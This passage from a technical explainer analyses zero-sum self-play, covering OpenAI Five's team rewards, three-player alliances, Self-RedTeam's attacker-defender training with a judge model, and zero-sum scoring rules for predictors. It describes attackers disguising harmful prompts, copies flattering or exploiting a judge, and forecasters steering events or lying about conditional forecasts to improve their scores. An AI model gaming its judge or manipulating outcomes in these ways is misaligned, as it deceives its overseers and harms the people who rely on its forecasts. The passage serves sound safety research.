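After the subtraction, team A's five rewards sum to A − B, which isn't constant, so the five copies can raise it together. For example, destroying an outer tower gives each of them +2.25 and each enemy −2.25. If a frozen copy of the network plays the other team, A − B is a real joint objective for team A's five copies of theta, with the gradient taken through their moves. The other five copies have the opposite objective, so the ten rewards sum to zero and the ten copies have no total they can increase together.

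A setting called team spirit, written τ, controls how far a hero's reward reflects this common objective:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

Each hero keeps only its own reward at τ = 0 and receives the average of its team's five rewards at τ = 1. Averaging doesn't change a team's total, so the ten rewards still sum to zero at every τ.

This is reward sharing limited to five seats, so it brings in the cross-seat terms only within each team.

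The subtraction and team spirit can jointly affect a hero's choice. For example, a hero might choose between collecting 50 gold, worth 0.3 points, and harassing the enemy team so that it collects 0.5 points less in total.

| Rule | Hero's reward for farming | Hero's reward for harassing |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction, τ = 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Subtraction, τ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Subtraction, τ = 1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

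Harassing improves A − B by 0.5, and farming improves it by only 0.3. But the benefit of harassing is spread over five heroes, so a hero prefers harassing only when the reward from farming is also shared among them.

OpenAI Five began with τ = 0.3 and ended with τ = 1. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, because only the team's success matters, but they found that lower values made early gradients less noisy. In short test runs, τ = 0 worked best at the very start, and 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

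At τ = 1, the game has only two seats for the purposes of the update. Each hero in team A receives (A − B)/5 and each hero in team B receives the negative of that. If S_A and S_B stand for the log-probability gradients of the two teams, added up over their heroes, one episode's update is

(A − B)/5 × (S_A − S_B)

which has the same form as in an ordinary zero-sum game for two.

### Time, lanes and terms outside the reward

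Heroes become much stronger as a game goes on, so late events would dominate the rewards. To compensate, the program multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes played. The factor is the same for all ten heroes at any moment, so rewards that sum to zero still do so afterwards. The result of the game keeps its full weight, but its rewards sum to zero separately.

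A nonzero total would no longer be constant after this step. As with discounting, if ten heroes always received 1 point in total, that point would be worth more the sooner they earned it.

The lane penalty is a harder case. Three paths, or lanes, connect the two bases, and the early agents tended to crowd into one lane as a group of five. To make them try other strategies, OpenAI randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes and penalized it 0.15 points for every second it spent in the wrong one. Both teams could avoid the penalty by obeying the assignments, so if the penalty were left out of the subtraction, it would give all ten copies a joint objective, as GameSmith's penalty for overlong replies does for two.

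It appears to fall inside. Berner and colleagues list the penalty in the same table as the other rewards, and say that the subtraction makes all their rewards zero-sum. A hero that spends ten seconds in the wrong lane thus loses 1.5 points, and each of the five enemies gains 0.3. The hero still has the full incentive to return to its lane, but obedience by everyone no longer increases the total. (The penalty may not have been worth the trouble, since a test run without it learned about as well.)

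The subtraction doesn't apply to other parts of the training. The program added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choices so that it doesn't settle on one strategy too early. All ten copies can collect this bonus at once. The network also learned to predict its own future rewards, using many of the same parameters that choose the moves, and every copy can improve at prediction without making another copy worse at it. Changes to theta can therefore improve either of these terms for all seats at once, which isn't possible for the game's rewards.

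Making rewards sum to zero also doesn't guarantee that they favour winning. An OpenAI researcher found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero let it beat the unaltered version about 55% of the time. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the change left the detailed rewards about the same. The teams were competing for points that usually, but not always, accompanied a win.

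### What the assumption of two players adds

The summed-return gradient is zero for any number of seats, as long as theta plays all of them and the total is constant. With n seats, it is

E[(R1 + … + Rn)(S1 + … + Sn)] = c × E[S1 + … + Sn] = 0

for the same reason as with two. The split into a joint and a competitive part carries over too:

R1 S1 + … + Rn Sn = (1/n) × (R1 + … + Rn)(S1 + … + Sn) + (1/n) × the sum of (Ri − Rj)(Si − Sj) over all pairs of seats

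When the total reward is constant, the first product averages to zero, so only pairwise differences between seats drive ordinary self-play.

What changes with a third seat is the position of smaller groups. In a two-player game, R2 = c − R1, so one seat can gain only what the other loses. In a three-player game,

R1 + R2 = c − R3

and seats 1 and 2 can both gain if seat 3 loses. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, put this in terms of Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. A zero-sum game never allows one for all the players, but it can allow one for an alliance of some of them.

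Theta therefore has no joint objective across all its seats, even with more than two players. The stronger claim that no two copies of theta have a common interest does require the two-player assumption. Dota 2's rules fix in advance which copies are on the same team. As Hughes and colleagues point out, players in fixed teams have to coordinate but never have to choose their allies.

### The odd one out pays

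A small game shows how an alliance can arise without fixed teams. Three seats each pick 0 or 1 without seeing the other picks. If one seat differs from the other two, it scores −2 and they score +1 each. If all three picks match, every seat scores 0, and in both cases the scores sum to 0.

Suppose that seat 3 picks at random. If seats 1 and 2 also pick at random, independently of each other, there are three kinds of outcome:

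| Outcome | Probability | Total for seats 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 1/4 | 0 |
| Seat 3 is the odd one out | 1/4 | +2 |
| Seat 1 or seat 2 is the odd one out | 1/2 | −1 |

The pair's average total is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If seats 1 and 2 always match instead, seat 3 matches them half the time and otherwise pays both. The pair's average total rises to 1, and seat 3's average return falls to −1.

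If the two allies match by always picking 1, seat 3 can pick 1 as well, and everyone scores 0. The alliance lasts only if they match in a way that seat 3 can't predict, for example by following a coin flip that only they can see. Seat 3 then loses 1 point on average whatever it does.

While one ally follows the coin and seat 3 picks at random, the other ally averages +0.5 by following the coin too and −0.5 by picking the opposite. Own-seat updates would therefore reinforce the alliance once it existed. If theta plays all three seats, training can strengthen cooperation between two copies at the expense of the third, even though the summed return stays at 0.

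*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies alliances of this kind, in which two players of a three-player zero-sum game agree on a joint strategy before play begins. Copies of one network don't automatically have such an agreement. Each copy draws its own moves at random, so copies with identical parameters at p = 1/2 still pick independently. To coordinate, they need shared information that their opponent lacks. The five heroes on a Dota 2 team have it because each sees whatever any of them sees.

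Without a shared signal, ordinary self-play leads to agreement among all three. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the seats' probabilities of picking 1. Seat 1's pick affects its own return only when the other two agree, because otherwise it receives +1 either way. Picking 1 rather than 0 gains it 2 points if both others pick 1, and costs it 2 points if both pick 0. The slope of its return is

2 × p2 × p3 − 2 × (1 − p2)(1 − p3) = 2(p2 + p3 − 1)

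If all seats pick 1 with the same probability p, each seat's slope is 4p − 2. They all pick 1 increasingly often when p is above 1/2, and 0 increasingly often when p is below 1/2. Role labels don't prevent this. If seats 1 and 2 always pick 1 and seat 3 always picks 0, seat 3's slope is +2, so it learns to pick 1 too.

### Alliances as social dilemmas

Hughes and colleagues use nearly the same game, called Matching. Each player gets 1/3 if all three pick the same option. If one player picks differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. Subtracting 1/3 from every payoff and multiplying by 6 gives the version above.

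In one experiment, a stubborn player always made the same pick, and the other two players learned by policy gradients. The two learners could do best by both making the opposite pick, which would give them 1/2 each. Unless they started with exactly that strategy, they learned to copy the stubborn player and received 1/3 each.

The slopes explain why. Let seat 3 always pick 1, and let seats 1 and 2 start at 1/2. In the rescaled game, the slopes with respect to their probabilities of picking 1 are:

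| | Through seat 1's moves | Through seat 2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 1's return | +1 | −2 |
| Seat 2's return | −2 | +1 |
| Seat 3's return | +1 | +1 |

Each column adds up to 0 because the total reward is constant. The own-seat slopes of seats 1 and 2 are positive, so both learn to pick 1 and join seat 3. But the entries for seats 1 and 2 add up to −1 in each column, so their combined reward would rise if they picked 0 more often.

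If the two seats shared their rewards, they would both move to 0 from this starting point and end with +1 each. Without shared rewards, they would not get there from this start, because a seat that picks 0 while the other picks 1 loses 2 points. Seat 1's own slope, 2 × p2, is positive whenever seat 2 has any chance of picking 1.

Hughes and colleagues say that two players face an alliance dilemma when, with the other players' policies held fixed, their game is a social dilemma like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection and better than cooperating with a defector. A player must also either gain by exploiting a cooperator (greed) or, as in Matching, do better by defecting against a defector than by cooperating with one (fear).

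Their other example, Odd One Out, shows the dilemma of greed. The player whose pick differs from the other two wins the whole point, and if all three picks match, each player again gets 1/3. Against a stubborn player, two learners using the same strategy do best if each copies its pick 3/4 of the time, which gives them 3/8 each. But each learner gains by being the only one to differ, so training tended to make both always differ from the stubborn player. That made the stubborn player the odd one out every time, and the learners got nothing.

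To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues sampled 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions per player and a constant total payoff. In each game, they tried 11 policies for the stubborn player, from always picking one action to always picking the other. At least one policy created an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games. The dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable, which makes sense because a predictable opponent gives the other two more to gain by working together.

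These players learned separately, each from its own experience, so the experiments show what the rewards encourage but don't test a network that shares its parameters across all three seats.

### Contracts

Hughes and colleagues also built the Gifting game, a toy model of economic competition in which three players can help one another with gifts. Players that learned independently ended in a three-way draw. When two players could make binding contracts about their future actions, pairs formed alliances and reached two-way draws. If the winners split a single point, as in Matching, an alliance raises each member's return from 1/3 to 1/2 and leaves the third player with nothing.

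The contracts added nothing to the total reward, but they removed the risk that one player would give and get nothing back, so each player's own return now favoured cooperation with its partner. Hughes and colleagues also tested contracts that the players enforced by punishment instead of by binding rules.

### How rare constant-sum games are

Hughes and colleagues chose games with more players partly because two-player zero-sum games are an unusual special case. They generated 1,000 two-player games with two actions each, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1, and measured how much the players' combined payoff varied across the four outcomes. Very few games came close to a constant total. They give no percentage, but for payoffs drawn this way, the probability that all four totals lie within 0.1 of one another is about 0.16%.

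Random payoffs poorly represent the games that developers choose for self-play, because people design most of those games to have a winner and a loser. Developers can also make other games zero-sum. OpenAI's subtraction does this for any two teams of equal size, including teams of one, whatever the original rewards were.

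## Self-RedTeam: judged outcomes and rewards added to them

In all the games so far, fixed rules decided the result. No simple rule can decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, so developers often leave that decision to another model, called a judge. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a self-play game built around such a judge. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and Self-RedTeam trains one language model both to write prompts that provoke bad replies and to answer such prompts safely. Because it uses a judge and adds several other rewards to the judge's verdict, it tests both the assumption that the reward function is fixed and the assumption that there are no outside terms.

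### One model attacks and defends

The attacker starts from a seed prompt, either a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it. It rewrites the seed to make a harmful request look more innocent or a harmless one more suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. Both roles use the same parameters theta but receive different instructions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues chose a single model for Self-RedTeam to save memory and let the model find its own blind spots. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead trains two language models against each other.

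The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains if its reply is harmless and loses if it is harmful. It also gains by refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses by doing the reverse. Without this second reward, it could win every game by refusing everything. If each reward is worth 1 point, the main outcomes are:

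| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, all the defender's replies are safe at a Nash equilibrium. An unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender and a safe one at least 0. If the defender replied unsafely to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always score −1. The defender would do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium. The judge decides what counts as safe, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

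As with SPIRAL, the model can improve, here by becoming safer, while the summed game reward stays at 0.

### Every reward, sorted

Self-RedTeam's full training signal has six parts:

| Component | Attacker | Defender | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of the reply | Gains if harmful | Gains if harmless | Mirrored |
| Refusal of the prompt | Gains if wrong for the prompt | Gains if right for the prompt | Mirrored |
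| Format | Gains by separating reasoning from answer | Same | Paid to each seat, whoever wins |
| Faithful revision | Gains if the rewritten prompt is as harmful or harmless as the seed | Nothing | Paid to the attacker, whoever wins |
| KL penalty | Loses by drifting from the starting model | Same | Charged to each seat, whoever wins |
| Imitation of sample answers (optional) | – | – | Separate from the game |

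The two mirrored rewards cancel in every episode. If each reward is worth 1 point, the format and revision rewards add up to between −3 and +3. The total is +3 when both copies use the right format and the attacker keeps the seed's intent, regardless of who wins. According to an appendix, adding these rewards would break the zero-sum structure that the safety theorem assumes.

Both copies can gain from the format reward, and they learned to follow the format quickly. In one set of experiments, the model's format violations fell below 10% after about 25 training steps. Once both copies almost always comply, the reward is nearly constant and has little further effect.

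Half of the seed prompts also skip the attacker and go to the defender unchanged. In those episodes, no attacker loses what the defender gains, so training theta to give better answers can raise the total reward. This applies to the full safety reward, not just a formatting bonus. Self-RedTeam is therefore partly a zero-sum game and partly ordinary single-player training.

### Safer replies, and an attacker that refuses

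Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table compares several versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first column gives the share of adversarial harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak set that drew a harmful reply. The second gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered, and the last gives its win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions.

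| Training | Harmful replies | Harmless prompts answered | General win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, with imitation | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with imitation | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play, without imitation | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |

Self-play improved safety more than training the defender on a fixed set of prompts, although the model refused harmless requests slightly more often. The optional imitation term kept the model's general answers good but reduced safety somewhat. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its prompts used the same tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% with self-play.

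When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the attacker, it refused to write the attack in 25% of the sampled cases, so the defender did not face a difficult prompt. This side effect could be mistaken for cooperation between the copies. The three Qwen models refused in at most 0.11% of cases.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues attribute the attacker's refusals to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, which can affect the attacker because both roles share parameters. The rewards don't explain the refusals, since an attacker that refuses gives the defender an easy win and, if the seed was harmful, probably also loses the revision reward.

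### When the reward depends on theta

Self-RedTeam's judge doesn't change during training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains its judge too, on the attacker's prompts and the replies to them, with labels decided by majority vote. The judge's later verdicts therefore depend on the players' earlier behavior. In the extreme case, a network could judge its own games, so every change to theta would also change the judge.

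If the rewards depend directly on theta, the derivative of J has two pieces:

gradient of J = E[(R1 + R2)(S1 + S2)] + E[d(R1 + R2)/dtheta]

The first piece comes from changes in how often each episode occurs, and the second from changes in the rewards an episode gives. If R1 + R2 = c in every episode and at every theta, the first piece is c × E[S1 + S2], which is zero as before. The second is the derivative of a constant, so it is also zero.

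The proof therefore does not need a fixed reward function. The individual rewards can change with theta as long as their sum does not. For example, a judge that becomes stricter with the defender moves points to the attacker and leaves the total unchanged.

The constant must be the same at every theta, though. If the two seats divided 1 point before an update and 1.2 points after it, the first piece would be zero both times but the second would not. A policy gradient method would miss this increase because it treats the judge's verdict as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate it. A search that scores whole networks, such as evolution strategies, could detect it.

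A changing judge creates no joint objective, but it can still make the training worthless by labeling harmful replies as safe. Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked for this by training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and testing the model with WildGuard and other benchmarks. The model did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 safety measures, so the gains don't seem to depend on exploiting the errors of one judge.

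### One verdict or two

Self-RedTeam computes both seats' rewards from the same labels, so a wrong label helps one seat as much as it hurts the other. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) similarly converts a single 1-to-5 score into complementary rewards for an attacker and a defender that share parameters. The paper's stated reason is that a zero-sum game prevents both objectives from improving at the same time.

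If a developer instead asked the judge to grade each copy of the model separately, a perfectly consistent judge would return opposite grades. A real judge might give both copies high grades for the same transcript, and they could then raise their total by learning which responses it grades highly.

For example, suppose each seat can flatter the judge. In one case, flattery raises only the flatterer's own grade, by 0.1. In the other, it makes the whole transcript more pleasant and raises both grades by 0.1. Each seat's reward is its own grade under separate verdicts, and its own grade minus the other seat's under a mirrored verdict. The table gives slopes with respect to the probability of flattery, which is the same in both seats.

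| | Raises own grade only | Raises both grades |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts: own-seat terms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Separate verdicts: summed-return gradient | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mirrored verdict: own-seat terms | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mirrored verdict: summed-return gradient | 0 | 0 |

If flattery raises both copies' grades, mirroring removes the reason to flatter. If it raises only the flatterer's grade, mirroring makes the total constant, but ordinary self-play still teaches both copies to flatter. This second case is the high-low game at stakes of 0.1. Mirroring therefore stops the copies from gaining together from the judge's mistakes, but each can still exploit those mistakes against the other.

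### Scales and weights

Even when a verdict gives the two roles opposite rewards, rescaling those rewards can stop them from summing to a constant. Self-RedTeam subtracts each role's average reward and divides by that role's standard deviation, both calculated from recent episodes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found this rescaling critical for training one model on opposing rewards.

Only the attacker receives the revision reward, and only the defender plays the episodes that skip the attacker, so the two seats' rewards can have different standard deviations. If the rewards were exact opposites in the same set of episodes, the standard deviations would be equal and the rescaled rewards would still cancel. Suppose instead that the attacker's standard deviation is 2 and the defender's is 1. When the attacker wins a verdict worth 1 point, its rescaled reward is 0.5 and the defender's is −1, so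 the sum is −0.5. When the defender wins, the sum is +0.5.

The scale depends on the transcripts, and therefore on theta. As with discounting, a scale that both seats share would do no harm in a zero-sum game, but if c = 1, the copies could gain by producing transcripts that increase the scale.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* weights the attacker's and defender's rewards by a chosen factor, λ, which has a similar effect. If the game is zero-sum, with reward R for the defender and −R for the attacker, and the defender's reward counts double, the weighted total is R. Following the full gradient of that total would train the model to defend well and attack badly.

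Ordinary self-play would not teach the model to attack badly, because it leaves out the cross-seat terms. The weights change how fast each seat learns. They can also determine which way a shared parameter moves when the two seats' updates would move it in opposite directions.

### When play chooses the next game

A developer may mix games whose rewards sum to different constants. If a coin flip chooses between games with a total of 0 and games with a total of 1, the expected total is 0.5 for every theta. The games can differ in any other way, as long as play does not influence the choice.

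Suppose two copies play high-low, then play a second game whose rewards total 1 after a draw and 0 after a win. At p = 1/2, the copies draw half the time, so their combined reward averages 0.5. If they always draw, it averages 1. The pair of games is therefore not constant-sum, even though each game is.

Ordinary self-play would reinforce draws for this reason only if the return covered both games. If the program treats each game as a separate episode, moves in the first game get no credit for rewards in the second. A search that scores networks on their total reward over a whole training session would still favour networks that draw. Rescaling both second games to the same total would remove the problem.

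Self-RedTeam avoids it by choosing independently of play which seed prompts to use and which of them skip the attacker. The attacker can influence whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, which changes what counts as a correct refusal. But that part of the reward is mirrored, so the total game reward stays at 0.

### An entropy bonus in the high-low game

Rewards added to the game's outcome can create a joint part even when the game itself is exactly zero-sum. If the two seats receive extra rewards B1 and B2, their total reward is c + B1 + B2, so the gradient of the summed return becomes the gradient of E[B1 + B2]. Half of this gradient enters ordinary self-play as the joint part.

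An entropy bonus is a common example. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a choice between high and low, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 at p = 1/2. Suppose each seat in the high-low game receives β × H as a bonus. Writing p and q for the two seats' probabilities of picking high, seat 1's expected return is

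p − q + β × H(p)

Its slope with respect to p is 1 − β ln(p/(1 − p)). The 1 comes from the game, where picking high always helps, and the rest comes from the bonus, which opposes a predictable choice. Seat 2 has the same slope, so training comes to rest when

1 = β ln(p/(1 − p))

With β = 0.5, ln(p/(1 − p)) must be 2, so p/(1 − p) = e² ≈ 7.39 and p ≈ 0.88. Without the bonus, training would push p towards 1.

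At p = 0.88, the joint part of the update is −1 and the competitive part is +1. The two copies would earn the highest total at p = 1/2, where their bonuses add up to 0.69. At p = 0.88 they add up to 0.37, and at p = 1 to nothing. The competition between the copies prevents them from reaching their joint optimum, but the bonus also prevents them from becoming the strongest possible players. A network that always picked high would beat them by an average of 0.12 per game. Other values of β give:

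| β | Resting point | Average loss to a network that always picks high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

This kind of resting point is called a quantal response equilibrium. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) gives the general formula, in which each option's probability is proportional to e^(expected payoff/β). *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) gives the same form for two-player zero-sum games. In high-low, the payoff for picking high is 1 more than for picking low whatever the opponent does, so the odds of picking high over low are e^(1/β).

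Researchers often want this effect. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that such equilibria help in designing algorithms that converge to a single solution. In matching pennies with role labels, for example, ordinary self-play circles around the equilibrium. An entropy bonus pulls both probabilities towards 1/2, so with small steps self-play converges to that point. A small bonus also needn't change the solution much. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves that the bonus's weight limits the distance between the new equilibrium and the original one.

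### KL penalties and format rewards

A KL penalty works much like an entropy bonus, but it pulls the policy towards the starting model instead of an even mixture. If the starting model picks high half the time, the penalty β × KL equals β × (0.69 − H), so with β = 0.5 training again stops at p = 0.88. If the starting model picks high only 20% of the time, training with the same β stops at p = 0.65. The copies' joint optimum is to stay identical to the starting model, where the penalty is zero.

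SPIRAL avoids this joint part by setting the penalty to zero. Self-RedTeam uses β = 0.01, which would make the penalty negligible for a single choice between high and low, but the penalty can add up over a long reply. If each token's log-probability is on average 0.1 higher than under the starting model, the penalty for a 500-token reply is 0.5 points.

The penalty can also be mirrored. In *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020), the two players' KL terms have opposite signs in a single value that one player maximizes and the other minimizes. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) does the same with entropy. Applied to the high-low game, this gives seat 1

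p − q + β × H(p) − β × H(q)

and seat 2 the negative of that. The sum is now always zero, yet training stops at the same value of p. Seat 1's moves don't affect H(q), so subtracting it leaves seat 1's slope unchanged, and the same holds for seat 2. Ordinary self-play therefore makes the same average updates whether the bonus creates a joint objective or not.

Mirroring matters when one seat's moves affect the other's bonus. In Self-RedTeam, an attacker might write a prompt so confusing that the defender fails to separate its reasoning from its answer. The defender then loses the format reward, but the attacker gains nothing. If the program mirrored the format reward, the attacker would have a reason to cause such failures, so breaking the zero-sum structure is arguably the better design here.

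Format rewards, length penalties and entropy bonuses thus give the copies a joint objective but usually don't reward them for helping each other. Each copy can earn more on its own by closing its tags correctly or writing shorter replies. In the wrestling experiments, by contrast, each robot could collect the exploration reward only while its opponent let the match continue. A bonus for long conversations or for transcripts a judge finds friendly could create a similar common interest.

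A KL penalty can preserve mutual help without rewarding it directly. If the starting model already tends to go easy on its opponent, the penalty lowers both copies' reward when they unlearn that tendency. In Self-RedTeam, the penalty would slightly favour keeping Llama's refusals to attack, even though the game's rewards discourage them.

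## Two copies of a predictor scored against each other

A forecast can change the event it describes. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, its readers may withdraw their money and cause one. A program trained to forecast accurately could therefore raise its score with forecasts that make events easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes removing this incentive with a zero-sum game, in which two predictors forecast the same event and each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. The design deliberately gives the predictors no joint objective, so that neither gains from a forecast that makes the event easier for both to predict.

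One network can play both seats. Because the rewards sum to a constant, the two copies can't raise their total by steering events. But ordinary self-play uses only the own-seat terms, and whether those terms train a copy to steer has to be calculated separately.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q can do no better on average than to report q, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The squared-error score is a strictly proper example. A forecast of p for a yes-or-no event scores −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

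−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores −0.21 on average, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both score −0.25.

The second term depends only on the event. It is −0.25 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain event, so even an honest forecaster scores better on predictable events. This does no harm as long as the forecast can't affect q. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

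### What a lone predictor gains by steering

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let the event's probability depend on the forecast p and write it as f(p). They call a forecast a fixed point if p = f(p), meaning it is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

Suppose f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p for the bank. The chance of a run is then 36% if the newspaper forecasts 0%, and 76% if it forecasts 100%. The only fixed point is 60%, but it doesn't earn the best score:

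| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | −0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | −0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | −0.234 |

A lone predictor does best by forecasting 80%. This overstates the danger by 12 points, but it also makes the run likelier and so easier to predict. The slope of the expected score has a part for each effect:

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1)

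where f′ is the slope of f. The first part, the accuracy term, pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second, the steering term, rewards moving the event's probability away from 1/2. At 60% the accuracy term is 0 and the steering term is +0.08, so the forecast rises.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested 948 random linear functions with five possible outcomes and found that the best-scoring forecast was, on average, 0.10 away from the actual probabilities. They also showed that, for yes-or-no events, a developer who knows how strongly forecasts can affect events can make the error as small as desired, but only with a rule that makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple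 class of rules that avoids it for yes-or-no events.

### The steering term between two copies

Now let two copies forecast p1 and p2, and let the chance of a run be f(m), where m is the average of the two forecasts. Subtracting one squared-error score from the other gives

E[R1] = 2(p1 − p2)(f(m) − m)

and E[R2] is the negative of this, so the summed-return gradient is zero.

As in the high-low game, the own-seat terms can still be nonzero. The slope of seat 1's expected reward through its own forecast is

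2(f(m) − p1) + f′(m)(p1 − p2)

The first part is again the accuracy term and the second the steering term. Two copies with the same parameters and the same input make the same forecast, so p1 = p2 = p and the steering term is zero. A likelier run would change both copies' scores by the same amount, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is 2(f(p) − p). Seat 2 has the same slope, so the own-seat terms total

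4(f(p) − p)

which is zero only at a fixed point. If both copies start at 80%, the lone predictor's optimum, the total is 4 × (0.68 − 0.80) = −0.48. Training therefore lowers the forecast until it reaches 60%. The steering term cancels under any smooth scoring rule, because two equal forecasts receive equal scores whatever happens.

A lone predictor would follow the same direction if its training ignored how the forecast affects the event. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines this case. There, a stop-gradient blocks differentiation through part of the calculation, which keeps the predictor from optimizing the outcome. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect because it treats each outcome as given.

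The zero-sum reward matters when something other than this simple gradient selects the forecasts. Hudson's examples include a model that searches for the forecast with the best expected score, and a developer who keeps the best-scoring models from a population. Suppose such a search tries raising a forecast from 60% to 61%. A lone predictor's expected score rises by about 0.0008, so the search keeps the change. If one of two copies makes the change while the other stays at 60%, its reward falls by 0.00006, so the search rejects the change.

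### Several fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues give another function for the bank:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Self-play has fixed points at forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. Two copies that make the same forecast receive 0 on average at each of these points, so the reward does not favor a 10% chance of a run over a 90% chance. Small own-seat updates lead to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it.

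In this example, a lone predictor scores best by forecasting a 100% chance of a run, which makes the actual chance 94.6%. Competition removes this harmful incentive to forecast certainty, but it adds no incentive to protect the bank.

At 60% the own-seat terms are zero, but a copy can still gain by steering. If it raises its forecast to 70% while the other stays at 60%, the chance of a run rises to 66%. The 70% forecast is then slightly closer to that chance, and the copy wins about 0.002 from its opponent. A copy can profit from steering only at the other's expense.

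Publishing only one of the forecasts prevents this. Suppose the second copy sees the first copy's published forecast p1 before making its own. It can then report f(p1) exactly, and the first copy loses (p1 − f(p1))² on average. The first copy can avoid this loss only by publishing a fixed point, and all three fixed points are equally good for it.

### Forecasts conditional on an action

An honest forecast of a bank run does little to help the bank's customers. Hudson's main proposal is therefore to ask for a more useful forecast, one of what would happen under each action a decision-maker could take. Because this forecast specifies the reaction to it, it has no other way to influence the outcome.

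The conference version, also called *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), illustrates the problem with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. A lone predictor scores best by forecasting exactly 70%, because the patient then gets no extra care and the forecast is only 20 percentage points too low.

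Asking a lone predictor for two conditional forecasts doesn't solve this. If it honestly reports a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it, the hospital provides the care and the predictor's expected squared-error score is −0.16. If it instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score improves to −0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because the hospital never provides the extra care. Hudson cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm (2010) that no scoring rule can prevent this for a lone predictor if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

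With two predictors, Hudson adds a rule that when they disagree, the hospital judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts. Suppose both predictors tell the lie above. Their scores are equal, so each receives 0. If the first switches to an honest 20%, the hospital believes it and provides the care. The second predictor's forecast of 95% is then off by 75 percentage points, and the first receives 0.75² − 0², or about 0.56.

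Under this rule, lies that make a bad action look good are not an equilibrium either. If both predictors claim that the risk without extra care is only 10%, the hospital withholds the care. One of them can then win 0.64 by reporting the true 90%, which doesn't change the decision because the hospital still acts on the other's 10%.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action that is truly best by its own preferences, and both predictors forecast that action honestly. The proof has several conditions:

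- Both predictors know the true probabilities for every action.
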